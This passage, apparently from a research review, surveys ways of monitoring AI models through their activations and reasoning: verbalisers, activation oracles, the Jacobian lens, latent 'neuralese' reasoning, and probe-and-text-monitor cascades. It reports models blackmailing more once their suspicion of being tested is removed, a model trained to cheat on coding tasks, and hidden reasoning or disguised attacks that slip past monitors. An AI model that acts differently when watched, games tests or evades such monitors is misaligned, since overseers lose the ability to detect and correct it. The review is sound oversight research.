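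Bazzani and Mossing found the same sensitivity in Qwen3-8B. For six of the models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret, a verbaliser trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer it had not been trained on. They then built a verbaliser that receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 together. It was better at finding these words and about as good or better on most other tests.

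Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but some then stayed flat or got worse while the reconstructions continued to improve. For example, the verbaliser got worse at naming the period in which a book was written. A possible explanation is that this information does little to help rebuild the activation, so the verbaliser gradually replaces it with something that does.

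In the same experiments, Qwen3-8B usually judged a writer's age group or native language, or a book's period, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Its activations contained information that the model couldn't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the descriptions. On these questions, an overseer with access to a stronger model would have done better to have that model read the text.

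### Asking an activation a question

Unlike a verbaliser, which produces an open-ended description of a model's activations, an activation oracle answers a particular question about them, such as "Is the model trying to hide something?" Anthropic presented oracles as a way to uncover secrets. In its example, a model was trained to play Taboo, giving hints for a word without ever saying it, and the oracle named the word from the model's activations.

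The oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the target. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token. After the second layer, the software adds the activation h to the vector r at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length as r:

new vector = r + ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

The oracle then writes an answer in the usual way. It learns by answering questions about a hidden system prompt, predicting the words just before or after the activation, and doing other tasks with known answers.

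Asking a question makes an oracle's output easier to use, but the oracle can also use the question to guess the answer. If you ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a sensible answer without reading the activation. A verbaliser that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a request to bypass an electronic lock, and it invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable. Simple rewordings of a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

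Researchers can control for some of this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes asking the oracle its question about evaluation or deployment twice, with the two options in opposite orders. Averaging the results cancels out any preference for whichever option came last.

Activation oracles have had a mixed record on safety questions. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public oracles for Qwen3 models and found that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When asked for specifics, the oracles gave confident but made-up details. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle infers the nearby words and bases its answer on them.

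Bauer and colleagues changed the oracle's training to address these problems. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part using activations from the first, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text alone. They also gave it activations from five neighbouring layers. On their tests, where 0 is chance, the oracle's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Its score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%, and its answers became more specific.

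They also found that some of the earlier failures came from how answers were scored. On a test for flattery, an oracle answered "No" to nearly everything and was right only half the time. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the scores contained information that its answers didn't show.

Asking several times can filter out invented answers. On the Taboo test, a single answer was right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight of the ten agreed on, 94% of those were right, but they got an answer in only 19% of cases.

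Two of their other results are discouraging for monitoring. Oracles trained on the tasks from Ivanova and colleagues generally matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. Bauer and colleagues also once trained a model on the same tasks using the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They consider that comparison too uncertain to be strong evidence. If it held up, oracles could still help researchers find out what a particular activation contains, but Bauer and colleagues say oracles would have no advantage as monitors.

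An oracle can also miss information that is clearly present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle answers "No" when asked whether a model is hiding something, the model may be hiding nothing, or the oracle may be unable to read the relevant part of the model's state.

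### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. It doesn't require training a second language model, and its output is a ranked list of single words, which leaves less room for a made-up explanation.

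To find these directions, imagine adding a tiny amount to one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t. This slightly changes the numbers in the last layer, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of how much each final number changes for each number you nudge. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(vector at layer ℓ, position t), for t′ at or after t

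On any one prompt, a nudge might lead to "spider" for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging keeps the effects that hold across many contexts. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which turns a final vector into a probability for every word:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's unembedding table and norm is its usual rescaling. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the activation as if it were already the final vector. The two methods give similar results in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable results in earlier layers.

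Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8" without ever writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6", so the model was evidently using the unstated word to reach its answer. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5.

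The researchers call the part of the activations that the lens can read the J-space. It consists of the vectors you can build by adding up a small number of these word directions, typically 25 or fewer. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations but has a disproportionately large influence. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped in the representation of a different item. Swapping only the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping only the part outside, which contained about 93% of the variation. A description of an activation could therefore account for 90% of the variation and still miss most of the content available for the model's answers.

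The lens also allowed a stronger test of whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5's activations contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for about thirty such words and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13. So its suspicion was one reason for its good behaviour, although it still declined to attempt blackmail in 93% of runs after the removal. A text monitor would have detected the suspicion in most of the original runs, but access to the activations let the researchers remove it and measure the effect.

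Anthropic also tried the lens on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its activations as it began to reply, and hardly ever in those of a normal model. But these words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating and before it had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect what it had read. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of a problem.

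### What the lens doesn't show

The obvious objection is that a model may use information that it isn't ready to put into words. Anthropic's own experiments provide a good example. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
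| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Writes in Spanish | Writes in Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

To continue the passage, the model has to use the fact that the passage is in Spanish. It must get this from a part of its state that the swap didn't change.

In that experiment, "Spanish" still appeared in the lens during all four tasks. In a second experiment, the model had to continue a text whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires keeping track of each line's length. The model broke its lines in the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked directly for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". The model used the line length in both tasks, but the lens showed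 it only when the task was to report it.

Anthropic interprets this as the difference between flexible reasoning, which passes through the J-space, and automatic processing, which doesn't have to. It accepts that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space if the model has practised it enough. That would be a serious gap for a monitor, since models get a lot of practice in training. Nobody can yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

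The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, so an idea such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, if at all. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "user", "model" and "deceive" could mean that the model intends to deceive the user or that it suspects the user of deceiving it. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

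In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment accepts the main finding and reports replicating it on Qwen 3.6 27B. But on some prompts in the replication, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the unstated step, so those results are weaker evidence that the model reasons through that step. The reviewer expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations during an audit, but expects many false positives and wouldn't rely on it to flag everything important.

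*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) helps explain what the lens tends to miss. The lens averages over positions, which favours directions that strongly affect the output and whose content persists from token to token. Tests on open models confirmed that the lens finds such directions better than other linear methods. It is therefore less likely to show a brief calculation that affects one decision and then disappears than a topic that runs through a whole conversation.

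## What changes when a model reasons in vectors instead of words?

Verbalisers and lenses are meant to recover words from the vectors that an ordinary model computes before it produces a token. A designer can also build a model that does some of its reasoning without producing tokens. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese" when the hidden chains are long. Latent reasoning removes the limit that makes written reasoning so useful to an overseer. In an ordinary model, a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a word.

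### Feeding a vector back into the model

The best-known method is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, describe how it works. The model reads a question, followed by a special token that starts the reasoning. An ordinary model would now turn its final vector into probabilities, draw a token and look up that token's embedding. Coconut skips all of this:

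ordinary model: next input = embedding of a token drawn from softmax(W × h)

Coconut: next input = h

Here h is the vector from the last layer and W is the unembedding table. After a fixed number of these steps (six in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments), another special token switches the model back to writing, and the model gives its answer.

With six vectors, a 32-layer model can run up to 224 layers in sequence before it writes anything, 32 for the starting token and 32 for each vector. It doesn't have to choose one word at each step, so h can represent several options at once. Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut uses this to follow several lines of reasoning in parallel.

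A pretrained model has never received the hidden state h as an input, so it has to learn how to use it. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, and training replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time until none are left. A later method, CODI, trains a single model to reason in both words and vectors, and trains its internal state just before the answer to match in both cases. Both methods use solutions written in words as training data, which may keep their vectors closer to language than they would otherwise be.

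### Loops and drafts

A looped transformer runs each token's vector through the same layers several times before it produces the next token. This adds depth without adding weights. Ouro, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, applies its 48 layers four times, which makes it as deep as a 192-layer model. It still produces a token after the fourth loop, so longer reasoning normally has to pass through text.

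How long a hidden chain of reasoning can grow depends on how the model uses its cache. Normally, each pass reads only what the same pass stored for earlier tokens. If a designer instead lets the first pass read what the last pass stored, results can return to the start of the model without appearing in the text. The hidden chain can then grow with every token, even if the tokens are filler.

A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of text and revises all of it in parallel. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied one such model from Google DeepMind, where they work. Each block has 256 positions and starts as random tokens. On each pass, the model predicts every position at once, keeps the tokens it is confident about and replaces the others with new random ones. It makes up to 48 passes, though 12 to 16 are usually enough.

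DiffusionGemma also hands itself a vector for each position, which is an average of the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. If it gives "eight" a probability of 60% and "nine" 40%, the next pass receives

0.6 × embedding of "eight" + 0.4 × embedding of "nine"

The model can therefore carry its indecision forward, which it couldn't do with a single token.

For a 32-layer model, the designs would compare like this:

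| Design | What one step hands to the next | Most layers in sequence without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A token and the cache | 32 |
| Looped transformer, four passes | A token and the cache | 128 |
| Coconut, six vectors | A vector and the cache | 224 |
| Diffusion, 48 passes | A draft and a vector for each position | 1,536, or about 32 if people can read the drafts and vectors |

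### Why build such a model, and how far has it got?

Supporters of reasoning in vectors argue that writing a token discards most of what the model has just computed. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* by Aviss (2026), for example, argues that a transformer has to rebuild its reasoning from the cache at every new position. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that a model that can reason in vectors can still write things down when that helps, so in the limit it can do everything an ordinary model can and more.

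The main drawback of reasoning in vectors is that it makes models harder to train. When an ordinary transformer trains on a text of 1,000 tokens, it can process all the positions at the same time because every input is already available. If each position needs the finished vector from the one before, the model has to process them one after another. Developers also have a vast amount of human reasoning in words to train models on, but nothing comparable in vectors. Developers and customers would also lose a record that helps them find out why a model failed.

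Aviss found a way to reduce the computation needed for training. The method changes each layer of an existing 27-billion-parameter model so that it mixes in about 3% of the same layer's vector from the previous token. During training, the model runs once without the mixing, then runs again with each position using the previous position's result from the first run. With one to four passes per token, the model scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 46% for a similarly trained model without the change. However, the 61% is an upper limit because an oracle chose the best number of passes for each question, and in real use nobody would know which number gives the right answer.

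Methods like Coconut have done less well. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on simple maths problems:

| How the model answers | Correct | Tokens or vectors used |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 30% | 4 |
| After reasoning in vectors (Coconut) | 36% | 10 |
| After reasoning in vectors (CODI) | 56% | 13 |
| After reasoning in words | 59% | 30 |

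CODI performed nearly as well as written reasoning with less than half as many steps. But in models with more than about a billion parameters, existing methods for reasoning in vectors do worse than written reasoning, and the gap widens as models grow.

Developers have built larger models with the other designs. DiffusionGemma has 26 billion parameters, and Loopie, a looped model from July 2026, has 20 billion and makes two passes. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also a looped transformer. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the report. As of late 2026, no developer has publicly shown a leading model that replaces its long written reasoning with vectors.

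### Decoding the vectors

Before trying to read the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the models needed them by ending the reasoning early and checking whether the answer changed. On two logic tests, where a model must follow a chain of statements such as "every cat is a mammal", the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their steps.

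The researchers then trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in vectors. On the logic tests, reasoning in vectors improved accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points over answering immediately, so Coconut's high scores on these tests probably came from its training data. This is evidence against the idea that Coconut solves them by searching in parallel. It also means these tests can't show whether reasoning in vectors is readable.

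The models did need their vectors for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens to list the ten most likely tokens for each vector. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for three of the vectors were "30", "40" and "70", the two subtotals and the answer.

When the model's answer was correct, researchers could find a known solution in its vectors 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. When the answer was wrong, they found one 24% to 36% of the time. They found solutions to unrelated problems in at most 8% of cases, so the matches were not just chance. Three of the four models mostly stored the results of calculations and not the numbers that went into them, so the researchers had to take those numbers from the question.

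An overseer usually doesn't have the solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the reasoning without it. They guessed which calculation each vector contained, then tested each guess by changing the question. For example, if a vector contains 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 4 in the question should change the vector's top number from 30 to 40.

With Coconut on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), this method recovered a complete chain of reasoning for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. It recovered complete chains much less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points. Across the models, it recovered a chain for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. A missing chain could therefore warn an overseer that an answer is wrong, but the overseer would have no explanation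 when they most want one.

Other tests, which needed only existing interpretability tools, show that a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B uses the numbers it stores. On three-step maths problems, the first subtotal appeared in the third vector and the second in the fifth. Replacing either vector with an average of vectors from other problems didn't change accuracy when those problems had the same subtotal, but lowered it when they had a different one.

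These results show that reasoning in vectors can be readable, but they are weak evidence about large models. The models had at most about a billion parameters and used a handful of vectors. Their intermediate results were single numbers, which are easy to show in a list of tokens, but no single token obviously represents a plan to deceive someone. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 Small to the larger Llama model also reduced the share of chains that Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify by up to 49 percentage points, though the share for CODI barely changed. They warn that a model that learned to reason in vectors during pretraining, without written solutions to imitate, might be much harder to decode.

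### Detecting a hint without written reasoning

An overseer may not need to decode the reasoning to detect a problem. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether a monitor could tell that a hint had changed a model's answer. It compared versions of Llama-3.2-1B that answered immediately, reasoned in words, or reasoned in vectors using CODI or SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI that also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into a written step.

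The hint was a remark from the user that contained the correct answer. The original vector models didn't exploit it, and CODI's accuracy on maths problems fell from 56% to 31% when the hint was present. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all the models to use hints, so they were testing a behaviour they had trained into the models.

The text monitor in this table was a fine-tuned language model that read the written reasoning or, for models that reason in vectors, the output of the logit lens. The probe read the activations at the answer. The figures are approximate average AUROCs.

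| How the model reasons | Text monitor, maths | Probe, maths | Text monitor, general questions | Probe, general questions | Probe, unfamiliar general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Words | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Vectors, CODI | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Vectors, SIM-CoT | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in words or vectors. On maths problems, written reasoning helped the monitor because it often contradicted the model's answer. When a hint had changed the answer, it disagreed with the last calculation in the reasoning 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On general questions, a model can find a plausible argument for almost any option, so contradictions were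 much rarer and the text monitor did worse.

The last column makes the conclusion less reassuring, because on unfamiliar general questions the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing, and the probe for CODI lost much more accuracy than the one for the model that reasoned in words. SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help on these questions either, even though the model had been trained to make its vectors decodable. The decoder turned nearly every vector into the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People".

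Detecting whether a model used a hint is an easy test for a probe, because following a hint takes little reasoning. In maths, probes detected hint use equally well when the model did no reasoning. The experiment doesn't test whether a probe could replace written reasoning for catching long plans.

### Reading a diffusion model's drafts

DiffusionGemma is a better guide to large models because it has 26 billion parameters and does ordinary tasks. Engels and colleagues compared its opaque serial depth with that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations a model can run without passing through something a person can interpret. DiffusionGemma's is up to 28.6 times Gemma's if nobody can interpret what it carries from one pass to the next, but only 1.1 times if people can.

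To find out which figure is more realistic, the researchers limited the information in the vectors. At each position, they kept only the information about tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests, so it doesn't seem to need any information hidden in the less likely tokens.

They then looked at which tokens these were in answers to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first passes, more than 85% matched or resembled a word no more than ten positions away in the finished text. The vectors therefore mostly contained guesses about the finished text, which supports the lower figure, though the remaining tokens could still contain something important.

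Readable drafts don't always show how the model reached its answer. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer before explaining. It first wrote 9, then filled in the explanation below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Someone reading only the finished text would see an answer followed by a justification, when the model had in fact used the explanation to correct the answer.

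In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it. The 3 did not appear in the finished text, so a monitor would have to read the drafts to see it.

Engels and colleagues also ran OpenAI's monitorability tests on both models and got similar scores, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning. This is encouraging, but DiffusionGemma's reasoning in these tests ran over many blocks. It finishes each block before starting the next, so much of the reasoning still passed through finished text, as in an ordinary model. The one test of actual misbehaviour produced no result because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

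Much of this readability comes from DiffusionGemma's design, which builds vectors from word embeddings, whereas Coconut passes on its last layer's output. The researchers warn that other designs, or a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, could make the vectors much harder to interpret.

### What an overseer loses

A model that reasons in vectors leaves no written record of its reasoning. The overseer still has the prompt, the actions and the answer, and can save the vectors during the run or usually recompute them afterwards. Recomputing a long chain of vectors may be less exact than replaying text, because small numerical differences build up without tokens to round them off.

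The vectors are also convenient to inspect. In Coconut, a result that has to return to the first layer must pass through one of a few known vectors. Researchers could apply a probe, a verbaliser or the Jacobian lens directly to these vectors, and Engels and colleagues suggest trying verbalisers if simpler tools stop working.

If models reasoned in vectors, outsiders would lose more information than the developer would. In the Hugging Face incident, the outside investigators had only transcripts. Had the agents reasoned in vectors, the investigators could have seen what the agents did, but not the reasoning they used to dismiss their doubts.

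Activation monitors would also be harder to check, because researchers often use written reasoning to do so, as Cooney and colleagues did with their lie detectors. Without that text, developers would have fewer reliable examples for training a deception probe, even though they would depend on the probe more.

### Should developers adopt it?

The safety argument against latent reasoning is that people would lose one of their few ways to see a model plan something harmful. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how design decisions affect monitoring. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that monitoring could rapidly become much harder if models reason in hidden loops or if agents send each other vectors. *13 Arguments* doubts that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if latent reasoning proved much more capable.

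The report about Astra turned this into a public dispute. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If he is right, Astra still has to write down most of its reasoning on long problems. Some critics object to any step in this direction because it weakens the norm against trading readable reasoning for performance. A looped model also makes further steps easy, since a developer may be able to add passes without building a new model.

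Pachocki's figure is relevant to how much Astra can do without writing, but doesn't settle it. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that Astra seems able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". GPT-4 could do little in one step. Either a modest increase in depth helps a great deal, or most of the improvement comes from something else.

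In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and a team at OpenAI give evidence for the second explanation. They report that models reason better without writing when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) makes a similar argument and asks all leading developers to publish figures on this relationship. Keeping models shallow would therefore slow the loss of readable reasoning but probably wouldn't prevent it.

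Redwood Research wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to let outsiders verify the figures. It treats this depth as a proxy for how much reasoning a model can do in sequence without writing it down, and sets out the calculation in a separate document. Agents that share parts of their caches could exchange a lot of hidden information with only a small increase in depth, so Redwood Research wants companies to disclose such sharing separately. It also asks for stress tests, in which researchers prompt or train a model to carry out a harmful task without revealing it in its reasoning.

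## What does each kind of monitoring cost, and how are they combined?

If models do more of their reasoning without words, developers will have to rely more on activations. Checking activations while the model runs takes little compute, but storing them takes a lot of space, and a probe works only on the model it was built for. Text generally takes more compute to check but less space to store, and the same text monitor can be used on different models. Because of these differences, several large developers now use both.

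### Computing power

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out the cost of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per layer:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, roughly 21,000 times as many. A text monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost of running a service, according to Kramár and colleagues.

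Probes still slow a service down a little. Alfano, Stein and colleagues measured this on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). Their server held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and the probe sharing one of the model's four GPUs (the chips that run it), output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but the service then needed five GPUs, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth.

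*AI Safety at the Frontier paper highlights of May and June* points out that verbalisers take far more compute than probes because they generate hundreds of tokens to describe one activation. At 300 tokens per description, describing one activation for each token of a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000 tokens. That may be practical for investigating a few suspicious runs, but not for screening every run.

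### Storage and access

Suppose a model has 60 layers and computes 4,096 two-byte numbers per token at each:

60 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 491,520 bytes, or about 0.5 MB per token

The activations from a run of 10,000 tokens would take up about 5 GB, more than 100,000 times as much as the text, which would take up 40 kB at about four bytes per token. The difference matters at the scale of real investigations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) mentions that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in a recent inquiry into security incidents. If each had only 2,000 tokens, the text would fill about 4 TB and the activations about 470,000 TB.

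Nobody needs to keep all of this. One layer takes up 8 kB per token, a probe's score takes up only a few bytes, and a developer with the text and the weights can recompute the rest. But the weights may not stay available. Henry writes that the outside investigators of the July incident spent six days on site at OpenAI without being able to run the main model. An outside auditor can check transcripts by reading them or running any text monitor on them, without the developer's weights.

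Text is also easier to discuss, because a reviewer can show a colleague the sentence that caused an alarm and ask whether it is a real problem. A probe gives a score, such as 0.97, without a reason, so whoever receives it will usually have to read the text anyway.

### Training and retraining

A text monitor can start from a written instruction, which a developer can rewrite when the policy changes, but a probe has to learn the policy from labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on more than a million labelled passages from about 52,000 conversations, and its accuracy was still improving when they had used them all. A language model labelled each passage by working through a series of questions about it. The probe takes little compute to run partly because this model, acting as a text monitor, did the compute-heavy reading in advance.

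Developers have several ways to manage with fewer labels, none of them free:

- Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty. When they had very few bad examples, adding many harmless ones worked better on average than training on equal numbers of each.
- Tillman and Mossing add a question about the text before they read the activations. The probe then needs fewer labels, but the model has to process extra tokens on every check.
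- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use no labels. They pick out individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward blocks, whose function they can interpret. These usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one model. When the developer trains a new model, the same activations no longer mean the same thing, so someone has to run the examples through the new model and fit the probe again. For the Beam probe, that means processing 2.1 billion tokens. Saving one layer's activations for those tokens would take about 22 terabytes. This is manageable for a large company; Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting 3 billion activations from the open model Kimi K2 Thinking overnight. A text monitor carries over to the new model without retraining,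 though its threshold may need adjusting if the new model writes differently.

### Why rare misbehaviour leads to cascades

In the first section's example, 100 runs in a million are bad, and the monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless runs, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real.

A developer can't block every flagged run without annoying many innocent users, and people who review more than a hundred alarms for each real one will probably stop reading carefully. A text monitor with the same error rates would produce the same alarms and cost much more to run than the probe.

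In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks every run and passes suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more. The table shows the results for the same million runs, assuming the second monitor also catches 90% of the bad runs it reads and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The loose probe catches 98% of bad runs but flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Runs the text monitor reads | Bad runs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
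|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Text monitor alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Strict probe, then text monitor | 10,089 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Loose probe, then text monitor | 50,093 | 88 | 500 | 15% |

The text monitor's workload falls by 95% to 99%, but it can't catch anything the probe doesn't flag. This is a reason to set the probe's threshold low, even though the text monitor then has more to read.

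These figures probably understate false alarms. The harmless runs that reach the text monitor are the ones that look most like attacks, such as a student's questions about malware, so it may well flag them too. If it flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, the strict cascade would raise 2,000 false alarms, and only 4% of its alarms would be real.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers++ to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every layer of Claude as it writes. Its training averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a spike on one harmless word doesn't raise an alarm. When the running score crosses a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

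final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier

From December 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anyone. The probe referred 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges, or about one in 110 of those the probe referred.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others that use only text classifiers. They paid people to look for jailbreaks, and counted one as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

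| Design | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

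The clearest result is that the final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude. The evidence that it is also the most secure design is thin. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. If the design were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, the expected number would be 1.7, so finding only one wouldn't be surprising.

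Some of the refused requests were presumably dangerous, so the refusal rates aren't false-positive rates. The final design refused slightly more requests than the other two newer designs. On its own, the probe stopped almost as many recorded jailbreaks as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason to have another monitor check what it flags.

Getting the probe to perform well also took some work. In the experiments that led to this system, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed only as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

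### Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues designed their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. Anthropic's system, by contrast, can refuse an exchange only after the text classifier has read it.

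Some prompts to Gemini are extremely long, and the researchers tested attacks hidden in up to a million tokens of ordinary code. They also tested attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 11% | 99% | 48% |
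| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10% | 88% | 43% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 7% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 14% | 6% | 21% |

The mean probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over the whole prompt, which is mostly harmless code. The windowed probe avoids this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the training chips' memory.

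A cascade of the windowed probe and Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Referring 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. The saving is clear, but the improvement in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap. Neither the probe nor Flash was good at catching disguised attacks, and the researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

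### A probe that does without a reader

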